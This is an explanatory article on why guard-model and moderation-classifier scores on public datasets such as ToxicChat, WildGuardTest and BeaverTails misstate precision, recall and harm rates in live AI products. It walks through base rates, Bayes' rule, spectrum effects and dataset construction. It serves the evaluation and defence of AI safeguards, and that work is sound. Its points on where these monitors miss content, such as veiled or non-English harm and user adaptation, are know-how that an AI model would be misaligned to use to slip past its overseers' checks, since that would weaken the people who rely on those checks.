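# Why safety classifier scores on public datasets mislead about harm rates in deployment

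## What a safety classifier score measures

A safety classifier is a model that rates how harmful a piece of content is and flags it when the rating passes a threshold. Social networks run these models on posts, comments and images. Companies that offer AI assistants run them on what users type and what the assistant replies. A safety classifier built on a language model for this purpose is called a guard model. Developers usually compare safety classifiers by their scores on public datasets of texts already labelled harmful or harmless. People choosing a classifier for a product tend to treat these scores as forecasts of how much harm it will catch there and how often it will be wrong. Those forecasts depend on assumptions about the test data, the labels and the product that a high score does not guarantee.

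### From content to action

*Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) defines content moderation as a function f_p(x), which equals 1 if the content x is harmful under a target policy p and 0 otherwise. The function depends on the policy because the same sentence can break one company's rules and not another's. A safety classifier approximates this function by giving the content a score, usually between 0 and 1. Software flags the content if the score is above a threshold, and whoever runs the product decides what to do with flagged content.

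When a user asks a chat assistant how to build a weapon, a developer using OpenAI's moderation model can get two sets of results, one for the user's message and another for the assistant's reply. Each set has a score from 0 to 1 in each of thirteen harm categories, plus a true-or-false flag, according to OpenAI's current developer guide. The assistant still generates its reply, and the developer's own code determines whether to show it, send it to a human reviewer or act against the account. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals and "not as an automatic blocking decision", partly because even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful subject.

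Suppose a news site uses Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, and an insulting comment under an article scores 0.78. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the service's website recommended a threshold of 0.7, so the comment gets a flag. But the site might hide only comments above 0.9 and queue the rest for a moderator. The flagged comment may then stay up because the moderator is busy or disagrees with the flag.

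### Four outcomes and five metrics

Researchers test a classifier by running it on a labelled dataset and comparing each decision with the reference label, the human or machine judgement treated as correct. Each item falls into one of four cells. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested fourteen guard models on 79,331 items. The figures below are its results for Qwen Guard, a model from Alibaba, as percentages of all items (they total 100.1 because of rounding).

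| Reference label | Classifier flags the item | Classifier lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 46.0 (true positive) | 8.8 (false negative) |
| Harmless | 20.9 (false positive) | 24.4 (true negative) |

All the common metrics are ratios of these cells.

| Metric | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that match the label | 46.0 + 24.4 | 70% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are truly harmful | 46.0 / (46.0 + 20.9) | 69% |
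| Recall | Share of truly harmful items that the classifier flags | 46.0 / (46.0 + 8.8) | 84% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless items that the classifier flags | 20.9 / (20.9 + 24.4) | 46% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.69 × 0.84 / (0.69 + 0.84) | 0.76 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two. When Lin and colleagues tested OpenAI's 2023 moderation service on real chatbot messages, they measured a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 11.7%. The ordinary average of the two is 48%, but F1 is 20.6%. A classifier therefore cannot get a good F1 by flagging only the few items it is surest about.

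A filter can get a respectable F1 score by flagging everything if most of the test set is harmful. In the benchmark of Harsh and colleagues, 54.7% of items are harmful. A filter that flagged every item would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 54.7% and an F1 of about 0.71, higher than eight of the fourteen guard models. By contrast, when harmful items are rare, a filter that never flags anything is accurate nearly all the time. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) rejected plain accuracy as a check on their annotators for this reason in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, the paper behind OpenAI's moderation model.

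Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm, and Qwen Guard comes first. Their main results omit its false-positive rate of 46%, which means it flagged nearly half of the harmless items. All the harmless items come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text, and they count as harmless if Perspective API scored them at 0.5 or lower. About four in five of them scored above 0.3, based on the paper's figures for other cut-offs. Much of the harmless half is therefore borderline, and the false-positive rate on ordinary chat would probably be much lower.

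A classifier's score depends as much on the threshold as on the model. Qwen Guard sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe, so evaluators have to decide whether to count controversial content as safe or unsafe. Harsh and colleagues counted it as unsafe. Counting it as safe would have cut recall from 84% to 47%, raised precision from 69% to 89%, and moved the same model from first place to tenth.

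### Scores without a threshold

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by summarising performance across all thresholds. One way is to plot recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, as *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan et al., 2019) explains. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scoring gives 0.5. The proportion of harmful items in the test does not affect the area, because each comparison takes one item of each kind.

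The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. The area under it, often abbreviated AUPRC, is roughly a classifier's average precision as the threshold drops and it catches more of the harmful items. This area depends on the proportion of harmful items in the test. A classifier that scores items at random has an area equal to that proportion, so about 0.5 on a balanced set and 0.07 on a set with 7% harmful items. An area of 0.6 is therefore poor on the balanced set but fairly impressive on the set with 7% harmful items.

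The areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves both describe how well a classifier ranks content. A live product uses one or a few thresholds, and neither area gives the precision or recall at those thresholds.

### Where the public test data come from

Five datasets appear often in evaluations of safety classifiers. Markov and colleagues released OpenAI's moderation set with their paper. Borkan and colleagues, at Google's Jigsaw unit, released CivilComments, a collection of online comments, and Lin and colleagues built ToxicChat. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dataset of the same name. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced WildGuardTest and also tabulated the harmful and harmless items in OpenAI's set.

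| Dataset | Source of the text | Who labelled it | Size | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation set | Web pages and text generated by language models | OpenAI's annotators, using OpenAI's categories | 1,680 texts | 31% |
| CivilComments | Comments on independent English-language news sites, 2015–2017 | Crowd workers, usually up to ten per comment | 1,804,875 comments | 8% |
| ToxicChat | Users' first messages to a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna, March–April 2023 | Four researchers, after Perspective API had set aside low-scoring messages as non-toxic | 10,166 messages | 7% |
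| WildGuardTest | Prompts and replies generated by language models | Three crowd workers per item, by majority vote | 1,725 prompt-reply pairs | 44% of prompts |
| BeaverTails | Questions written to provoke harmful answers, with replies by the language model Alpaca-7B | More than 70 crowd workers | 333,963 labelled pairs, about 100,000 of them distinct | 55% |

Only ToxicChat consists of messages that people sent to an AI assistant for their own purposes, and it covers two weeks of one demo. In WildGuardTest and BeaverTails, the harmful share depends on how the datasets were built. For WildGuardTest, Rao and colleagues spread their harmful prompts over thirteen risk categories and added harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues started from "red-team" questions, written to test whether a model would misbehave,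 and gave them to a model with little safety training. These are sensible ways to build a hard test, but they were not meant to estimate how common harm is.

The share of a dataset that counts as harmful can depend on who uses it. Rao and colleagues used only the human-labelled messages in ToxicChat's test set, 13% of which are toxic. CivilComments records the proportion of annotators who called each comment toxic, so researchers have to choose a cut-off for counting a comment as harmful. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) counts a comment as toxic if a majority of its annotators called it toxic.

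Rao and colleagues tested OpenAI's early-2024 moderation service on several datasets and found an F1 of 79.0% on OpenAI's own dataset, 25.4% on ToxicChat and 12.1% on the prompts of WildGuardTest. Part of the gap comes from differing definitions, since OpenAI's dataset follows the categories that OpenAI trained its model to detect and the other two do not. An F1 describes a classifier at a particular threshold on a particular dataset, so none of the three numbers is the classifier's real F1.

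Published comparisons often merge such numbers into one. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with NVIDIA, ranks current guard models by their average F1 on WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. Each dataset gets equal weight, so XSTest's 450 hand-written prompts, which test for needless refusals, count as much as ToxicChat's 5,083 messages. Equal weighting is reasonable for a ranking because it keeps the largest set from dominating, but the average doesn't measure performance on the mix of messages that any product receives. Artificial Analysis notes that the field has no common standard for evaluating these models.

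### A published score up close

The documentation for OpenAI's free moderation model is a good example of what developers get to see. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced the current generation, built on the language model GPT-4o, on September 26, 2024. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a short note on that model, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which gives one performance figure for each category, the area under the precision-recall curve, measured only on text.

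| Category | AUPRC | Category | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.950 | Hate | 0.790 |
| Violence | 0.875 | Illicit | 0.747 |
| Sexual, minors | 0.872 | Illicit, violent | 0.725 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Hate, threatening | 0.711 |
| Harassment | 0.832 | Self-harm, instructions | 0.673 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.826 | Harassment, threatening | 0.637 |
| Violence, graphic | 0.822 | | |

The model may be good at sexual content and weak on threats, but the table is not enough to establish this. The note omits the number of test items and the share of harmful ones in each category. Without that share, readers cannot tell how far 0.637 is above chance. The note also gives no precision, recall or false-positive rate at the threshold where the model raises its flag, which developers who rely on the flag would need. It gives no figure for images, although the model accepts them.

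OpenAI discloses that it trains and tests the model on both production and public data, but reports results on a test set drawn only from public sources, along with several outside datasets. Markov and colleagues explained in 2022 that privacy and legal constraints kept them from sharing the test set that contained production traffic. The note links to the test set released with their paper, which described it as having eight categories. The note reports results for thirteen categories and does not explain where the labels for the other five came from.

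OpenAI ran these evaluations on the datasets available when it released the model in September 2024 and warns that they "do not cover more recent datasets or models". The sample code in its current guide uses the moderation model to check replies from GPT-6.2 Astra, a language model from late 2026, so a developer who follows the guide is screening text from a model that did not exist when OpenAI ran the tests. OpenAI has gone further for a different product, its classifier of child sexual abuse images. The model card that OpenAI (2026) published for it in November has separate parts on offline and online evaluation, including one on how to understand precision online.

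### Harm rate is a different quantity

What the operator of a product, its users and its regulators mostly want to know is the harm rate: the share of live traffic that is harmful and gets through the safeguards. Live traffic is the content that a deployed system actually receives or produces. If the classifier is the only safeguard and every flag leads to a block, then

harm rate = base rate × (1 − recall),

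where the base rate is the share of all items that are truly harmful and recall is recall on live traffic. Say recall is 84%. If 1% of items are harmful, 1,600 harmful items in every million get through. If 0.1% are harmful, 160 do. The same classifier, performing equally well, leaves ten times as much harm in one product as in the other.

On a social network, it also matters whether one counts items or views. A missed post with ten readers counts the same in a recall figure as one with a million, but the second accounts for almost all of the exposure.

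An AI assistant's harm rate also depends on its other safeguards. Rao and colleagues measured this with their guard model WildGuard, using 2,000 harmful prompts disguised to get past safety training. The language model Tulu 2 complied with 79.8% of the prompts when it ran alone and with 2.4% when WildGuard screened prompts and replies. A version of Tulu 2 with extra safety training complied with 2.3% without a filter and 0.7% with WildGuard. The same filter therefore reduced harmful compliance by 77 percentage points in one system and by less than two in the other. These percentages are not harm rates in deployment, because every prompt in the test was harmful and the test didn't measure how often such prompts arrive in practice.

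### Six premises

Harsh and colleagues offer their results as practical guidance for choosing guard models in production, and Artificial Analysis advises readers on which kind of model suits which product. Such advice requires six premises to get from a classifier's recall and precision on a public dataset to the conclusion that it will catch about the same share of the harm in a live product, with about the same share of its flags correct.

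1. *The test has the same base rate as live traffic.* Markov and colleagues found undesired content in 3.4% of randomly sampled production items, against 31% in the set they released. A lower base rate reduces precision even if the classifier treats every individual item exactly as before.

2. *The test has the same kinds of content.* Qwen Guard's recall in the benchmark of Harsh and colleagues ran from 98% on violence to 73% on threats. Its overall recall is an average over whatever mix the benchmark happened to contain, and a product with more threats in its traffic would see a lower one. The harmless content has to match as well, or the false-positive rate will not carry over.

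3. *The classifier has not seen the test.* Anyone can obtain these datasets, including people who assemble training data. A classifier that has memorised the answers gets the same credit as one that can work them out.

4. *The labels are right.* Precision and recall measure agreement with the reference label. Where the label is wrong, a correct decision counts as an error, and a classifier that shares the labeller's mistakes gets rewarded for them. About 85% of the labels in the benchmark of Harsh and colleagues come from the scores of another classifier, Perspective API.

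5. *The labels still mean what current policy means.* OpenAI's moderation model now has a category for advice on illicit acts, with "how to shoplift" as the example. The categories of 2022 had no place for such a text, so an annotator who followed them would have marked it as harmless.

6. *A flag leads to action.* Recall counts an item as caught once the classifier has flagged it. If the operator only logs the flag, or a reviewer reaches it after the post has gone round the network, the harm has got through and the recall figure is unchanged.

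## How rare harmful content lowers precision

A public test set may be half harmful, while live traffic may contain one harmful item in a thousand. This difference alone can lower a classifier's precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, from nearly 100% to nearly zero. Recall, the false-positive rate and the base rate determine the size of the drop.

### From recall to precision

Bayes' rule converts recall, the probability of a flag given harm, into precision, the probability of harm given a flag. Call recall r, the false-positive rate f and the base rate b. The classifier correctly flags a share r × b of all items and wrongly flags a share f × (1 − b), so

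precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. In a balanced test with a million items, it correctly flags 450,000 of the 500,000 harmful ones and wrongly flags 10,000 of the harmless ones, so its precision is 98%. If only 1,000 of the million items are harmful, it correctly flags 900 and wrongly flags 19,980, and its precision is 4%.

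| Base rate | Correct flags per million items | False flags per million items | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 10,000 | 98% | 0.94 | 94% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 18,000 | 83% | 0.87 | 97% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% | 0.46 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 19,980 | 4% | 0.08 | 98% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 19,998 | 0.4% | 0.01 | 98% |

From the top row to the bottom, false flags only double, but correct flags fall by a factor of 5,000.

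Anyone who reads the 98% as a forecast for a live product commits the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something was before the evidence came in. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites work on the fallacy from 1980. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

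The same rule is simpler in terms of odds. A flag multiplies the odds that an item is harmful by r / f, whatever the base rate. In the example, r / f is 45, so at a base rate of 0.1% a flag raises the odds from 1:999 to about 1:22. A reviewer who reads only flagged messages therefore finds about one harmful message in every 23, compared with one in 1,000 without the classifier. That could be very useful for a review queue, but it would be a poor basis for automatic blocking, because the product would refuse about 22 harmless messages for each harmful one it stopped.

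At a base rate b of 0.1%, a classifier with a recall r of 90% needs a false-positive rate of at most r × b / (1 − b) for half its flags to be correct. That is about 0.09%, or one false alarm per 1,110 harmless items. For 90% precision, the rate has to be about 0.01%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar example for defences against deception by AI-generated media. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 0.1% of legitimate interactions has a precision of 47.4% when one interaction in a thousand is an attack.

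Current guard models have false-positive rates well above this on public tests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a recall of 90.4% and a false-positive rate of 3.5% for its larger guard on an English benchmark. At those rates and a base rate of 0.1%, the guard's precision would be 2.5%.

An operator can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but this lowers recall, and some models lose nearly all of it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard model that reasons before giving a verdict. The model scored 99.8% of items at zero or one, leaving almost no room to adjust the threshold. With false positives limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall, and 1% is still eleven times the rate at which half the flags in the example would be correct.

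### Metrics that move with the base rate

Recall depends only on the harmful items in a test, and the false-positive rate depends only on the harmless ones. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) notes that adding harmless items of the same kind changes neither. The ROC curve and the area under it therefore also stay the same, apart from sampling noise.

Precision moves because it compares correct flags from one group with false flags from the other. F1 moves with it, since

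F1 = 2rb / (rb + f(1 − b) + b).

The precision-recall curve falls as harmful items become rarer, and so does the precision of random guessing, which equals the base rate. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) derives the curve for a new base rate by rescaling the precision at each level of recall.

Accuracy often rises as harmful items become rarer, even though precision falls sharply. Accuracy is the average of the classifier's success rates on harmful items (90% in the example) and harmless ones (98%), weighted by how common each is, so it approaches 98% as the share of harmful items shrinks.

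Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, show that a filter can have high accuracy and still miss most toxic comments. They built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from CivilComments, of which 5.9% were toxic under their cut-off. The filter removed 57,000 comments with a precision of 58% and a recall of 33%, so it left two thirds of the toxic comments in place. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, compared with about 94% for a filter that removed nothing.

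The example matters because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. When Wei and colleagues wrote, the preparatory document for the reporting templates asked for an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". They argue that regulators should interpret accuracy as precision and recall, which would show whether a platform removes too much or too little. But the keyword filter's precision applies only at its 5.9% base rate. Its false-positive rate is about 1.5%, so the same ten keywords would have a precision of about 96% on a balanced set and 2% at a base rate of 0.1%.

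A change in base rate can also reverse a ranking by F1. On a balanced test, the classifier from the worked example has an F1 of 0.94, while a stricter one with a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 0.2% has an F1 of 0.82. At a base rate of 1%, the first classifier's F1 falls to 0.46 and the stricter one's only to 0.74. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found a real case among detectors of AI-generated images. At a base rate of 1%, one detector has a precision of 57% and an ensemble of several has 13%, because the ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times as high. This reverses the practical conclusion from the paper's main results. A team that picks the top model from a leaderboard of F1 scores may therefore pick the wrong one for a product where harm is rare.

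### How common harm is in live products

Social networks estimate how common harm is by sampling views. Facebook (2019) described labelling a sample of the content people saw to find how much of it should not have been there, and called the result prevalence. In the second quarter of 2026, prevalence on Facebook was 0.07% to 0.08% for adult nudity and sexual activity and 0.20% to 0.21% for violent and graphic content, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). YouTube publishes a similar figure covering all its rules except those on spam. Google's *Transparency Report* puts it at 0.08% to 0.09% of views in the last quarter of 2024, down from 0.63% to 0.72% in late 2017.

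These figures are harm rates, and they understate the base rate that the platforms' classifiers face. Facebook (2021) described prevalence as the violating content that people see "because we missed it". If Facebook's safeguards prevented 90% of the views that nudity would otherwise have received, the base rate by views would be around 0.75%, ten times the published figure. The classifier in the worked example would then have a precision of 25%, rather than the 3% calculated from the published figure.

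Published prevalence also depends on the rules and the people who apply them. YouTube's figure rose slightly after it tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. On Instagram, the prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06%–0.07% to 0.09%–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to changes in how the company trains reviewers and organises their work.

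A few companies have disclosed how often sensitive conversations occur on their AI assistants. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% of users had a conversation with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, so a system that assesses users would have a higher base rate than one that assesses single messages. OpenAI warns that these estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

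Base rates also varied widely by category in OpenAI's earlier production traffic. Markov and colleagues found undesired content in 3.4% of randomly sampled items, including sexual content in 1.49%, self-harm in 0.09% and hateful threats in 0.03%. The overall 3.4% is therefore the wrong base rate for judging a flag that covers only self-harm.

Some published figures that look like base rates are actually flag rates. At a base rate of 0.05%, the classifier in the worked example would flag about 2% of messages, about 41 times the true share of harmful ones. The figures in *ShareChat* (2025) therefore call for caution, because they come from automatic detectors, which flagged toxic user text in 6.8% to 9.7% of a collection of chatbot conversations, depending on the detector. A flag rate still puts an upper limit on how much harmful content a classifier catches. *Constitutional Classifiers++*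 (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged 0.05% of live traffic, against 0.38% for an earlier version. The newer system therefore caught harmful content in at most one exchange in 2,000.

A small Polish study estimates more directly how often ordinary prompts are harmful. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, ran several guard models on 3,000 randomly sampled user prompts and had people check every prompt that any of them flagged. Their own guard flagged 85 prompts, of which 66 (2.2% of the sample) were harmful. The true base rate may be higher, because nobody checked the prompts that none of the models flagged.

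The table below compares these base rates with the harmful share of public test sets. The last column shows the precision that a classifier with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate would have on each.

| Data | Harmful share | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| **Live traffic** | | |
| ChatGPT messages, possible psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| ChatGPT messages, suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 2% |
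| OpenAI production samples, self-harm | 0.09% | 4% |
| OpenAI production samples, sexual content | 1.49% | 40% |
| Polish user prompts, any of five categories | at least 2.2% | at least 50% |
| OpenAI production samples, any category | 3.4% | 61% |
| **Public test sets** | | |
| ToxicChat | 7% | 77% |
| CivilComments | 8% | 80% |
| OpenAI moderation set | 31% | 95% |
| WildGuardTest (prompts) | 44% | 97% |
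| XSTest | 44% | 97% |
| BeaverTails | 55% | 98% |
| Gadzi Język | 100% | 100% |

The share for XSTest comes from the prompt counts in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026), which lists 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. Gadzi Język is a Polish set of 520 toxic prompts. All of them are harmful, so a classifier that flags one can be wrong about the category of harm but not about whether the prompt is harmful.

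Dataset builders collect so much harmful material because random samples contain very little of it. At a base rate of 0.05%, a random sample of 1,000 messages contains a harmful one only about two times in five, and annotators would spend nearly all their time on harmless text. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) gives rarity and labelling cost as the reasons why representative studies are slow. To collect training data, Markov and colleagues combined some random items with items that their current model rated as suspicious or classified with low confidence. This raised the undesired share from 3.4% to about 40%. Such a sample works well for finding a classifier's mistakes, but the precision measured on it is far higher than the precision on the original traffic.

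### Reporting recall and the false-positive rate instead

Developers could publish recall and the false-positive rate, and each operator could then calculate precision from its own base rate. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) takes a similar approach to comparing models, recalculating precision-based metrics for a fixed reference base rate. *Evaluating Deception* recommends giving precision for a range of plausible base rates, because operators rarely know theirs exactly. Both approaches would be clearly better than reporting only an F1 score.

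A false-positive rate that looks tiny can still mean many wrong decisions. Meta reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. In mid-2026, its enforcement precision on Facebook was about 91%, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven was a mistake. That precision is good for rare harms and shows that low precision is avoidable. But according to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the figure covers decisions by the company's systems and reviewers together, so it does not show what the classifiers would achieve alone.

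Most public tests are also too small to measure the false-positive rates that matter. Suppose a guard model raises no false alarms on the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. Its true false-positive rate on such prompts could be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. With a recall of 90% and a base rate of 0.1%, its precision could be anywhere from 7% to 100%. A test would need about 3,300 harmless items, with no false alarms, to establish that the rate is below 0.09%.

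Even a large test can give a misleading precision estimate if the live product has different kinds of harmful and harmless content, because recall and the false-positive rate then change too. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, ran their Polish classifier on several datasets with the same thresholds. It flagged 5.5% of the safe texts in their own validation data and 85.5% of the supposedly harmless posts in BAN-PL, a social media dataset where such posts are often full of profanity. With 90% recall and a 1% base rate, precision would be 14% at the first false-positive rate and 1% at the second.

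Górski and colleagues also tested some of the guard models that Wróbel and colleagues had run on live prompts. On PolyGuard-PL, a public set in which 43.7% of items are harmful, HerBERT-PL-Guard had an F1 of 0.82 and Bielik Guard 0.48. On the live prompts, Bielik Guard had the higher precision, at 78% compared with 32% for HerBERT-PL-Guard. Górski and colleagues attribute the reversed ranking to the much larger share of harmful items in the public sets.

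The base rate cannot be the whole explanation. A low base rate lowers every classifier's precision but doesn't change their ranking. The classifier with the higher ratio of recall to false positive rate is more precise at any base rate, and on PolyGuard-PL that was HerBERT-PL-Guard. Converting the PolyGuard-PL results to a base rate of 2.2% gives a precision of about 19% for HerBERT-PL-Guard and 4% for Bielik Guard, but on live prompts HerBERT-PL-Guard had less than half the precision of Bielik Guard. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the content, because Bielik Guard ran with different thresholds in the two studies and the labels followed different definitions of harm. Still, an operator who knew the base rate and applied the formula correctly could have chosen the less precise guard.

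## How the mix of content changes recall and false alarms

An operator who corrects a classifier's precision for the live base rate still assumes that recall and the false-positive rate will be the same in deployment as in the test. This is true under a base-rate shift, which changes only the proportion of harmful items (machine-learning papers often call it label shift). An example is abuse on a forum rising from one post in a hundred to one in fifty while the sort of abuse stays the same. Recall and the false-positive rate usually change under a content-mix shift, which is a change in the kinds of harmful and harmless items. For example, if abuse stays at one post in a hundred but sarcasm replaces open insults, the classifier will probably miss more of it.

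### How recall can fall when the classifier has not changed

Overall recall is an average of the recall on each kind of harmful content, weighted by how common each kind is among the harmful items. With two kinds,

recall = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are the shares of the two kinds and r₁ and r₂ the recall on each. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of explicit threats and 40% of veiled ones, in the test and in the product alike.

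| Per 1,000 harmful items | Explicit | Veiled | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public test | 900 | 100 | 855 + 40 | 89.5% |
| Live product | 300 | 700 | 285 + 280 | 56.5% |

If 1% of live items are harmful, the test result implies that the classifier will miss 1,050 harmful items per million items, but it will actually miss 4,350. Bayes' rule cannot correct this forecast because it takes recall as given. Like recall, the false-positive rate is a weighted average, taken over the kinds of harmless content.

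### The spectrum effect in medical tests

Medical researchers call this problem the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace it to a 1978 article by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed that studies with too narrow a range of patients can misrepresent how a test performs in practice. For example, a pregnancy test would look better at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, because most women at the clinic are either definitely pregnant or very likely not to be, while the community includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

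The effect arises because many conditions are a matter of degree. A doctor diagnoses diabetes when blood glucose is above a cut-off, and a small measurement error matters only for patients close to it. The test therefore makes more mistakes in a study that includes more of these patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this with two populations that had the same base rate of disease, 20%. The test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) was 85% in the population with many people near the cut-off and 98% in the one where the sick and the healthy formed two separate groups. Since the base rate was the same, only the mix could account for the difference.

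They also give a hypothetical example of a doctor who corrects for the base rate and still gets the wrong answer. In a study of a test for bacterial infection, the patients come from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic and the healthy controls from its orthopaedic clinic. The test has a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 3% in the study. About 10% of the doctor's own patients with such symptoms have a bacterial infection, so the doctor calculates that a positive result should be right 78% of the time. But in a general population the same test has a recall of 72% and a false-positive rate of 8%, and a positive result is right only half the time.

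Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, measured the effect on real blood samples. They compared several COVID-19 antibody tests with a laboratory assay on 856 residents of a German county, then repeated the analysis without the 241 people whose assay results were neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. The recall of the main tests rose by 2 to nearly 10 percentage points. The figures then closely resembled those the manufacturers had published.

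Studies that recruit patients and healthy controls separately are especially prone to this because they tend to compare "the sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy" (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021, *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*). That paper cites a review of 184 studies in which such designs inflated the diagnostic odds ratio, a combined measure of accuracy, about threefold. The effect does not always appear, however. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found no material change in accuracy after dropping four studies with separately recruited controls, although only five studies remained and the estimate of recall was imprecise.

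Harmfulness also varies by degree, and the benchmark of Harsh and colleagues shows the same pattern. Most of its labels come from Perspective API scores, and the researchers tried several cut-offs for counting a text as harmful. When they raised the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7, milder texts no longer counted as harmful, and Qwen Guard's recall rose from 71% to 92% even though its decisions hadn't changed. We can calculate from these figures that it flagged about 25% of the texts below 0.3 and 63% of those between 0.3 and 0.7. A test set without the middle group would make this guard look much better than it is on borderline content.

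### How dataset construction selects the mix

People who collect hate speech often search for slurs, which leaves out hateful posts that don't contain one. Developers may build training data in a similar way. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes generating prompts about explosives from words such as "bomb" and "TNT". If the training and test data both depend on obvious words, the test cannot measure how well the classifier works on text without them.

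*Selection by an earlier classifier.* Lin and colleagues reduced the labelling for ToxicChat by about 60% by using Perspective API to set aside low-scoring messages. In a trial, this would have missed only one toxic message in 48. They then evaluated classifiers on the human-labelled messages, which exclude the most obviously harmless ones. This exclusion hardly affects recall, but the false-positive rate is probably higher than it would be on all the messages the chatbot received.

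When a language model is asked to write a synthetic prompt that breaks a given rule, it tends to produce complete, fluent text about that rule. Users also send fragments, typos and requests that touch several subjects. Dataset builders decide how many synthetic examples each rule gets, so the proportions may not resemble any product's traffic.

Testing a guard on single messages can make the test harder than deployment, where the guard may see the whole conversation. ToxicChat contains only the first message of each conversation. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which introduces a small guard model of the same name, shows the guard each reply alone, as if a user had written it. *GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations with single messages about cybersecurity, and 13 of 14 guard models had a higher F1 on the conversations.

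More than 99% of ToxicChat is in English. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports that, on a multilingual set of toxic prompts, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 of 0.94 in English and 0.17 in Arabic. The larger Qwen3Guard model, whose training data included translations into many languages, had an F1 of 0.92 in English and an average of 0.84 across thirty less common languages. An English score is therefore weak evidence of performance in other languages unless the developer has tested them too.

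Some users also adapt to a filter once it is in place, so the harmful content in a live product may be harder to detect than the content in a fixed test dataset.

### From social media to chatbots

ToxicChat provided early evidence that a classifier trained on one kind of content can fail on another. In 2023, Lin and colleagues trained a separate copy of the same small language model on each of six existing toxicity datasets and tested each copy on ToxicChat.

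| Training data | Recall on ToxicChat | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 0% | 0.00 |
| HSTA | 16% | 0.19 |
| Jigsaw | 19% | 0.28 |
| ToxiGen | 61% | 0.31 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 68% | 0.48 |
| ConvAbuse | 47% | 0.52 |
| All six combined | 37% | 0.43 |
| ToxicChat's own training half | 69% | 0.72 |

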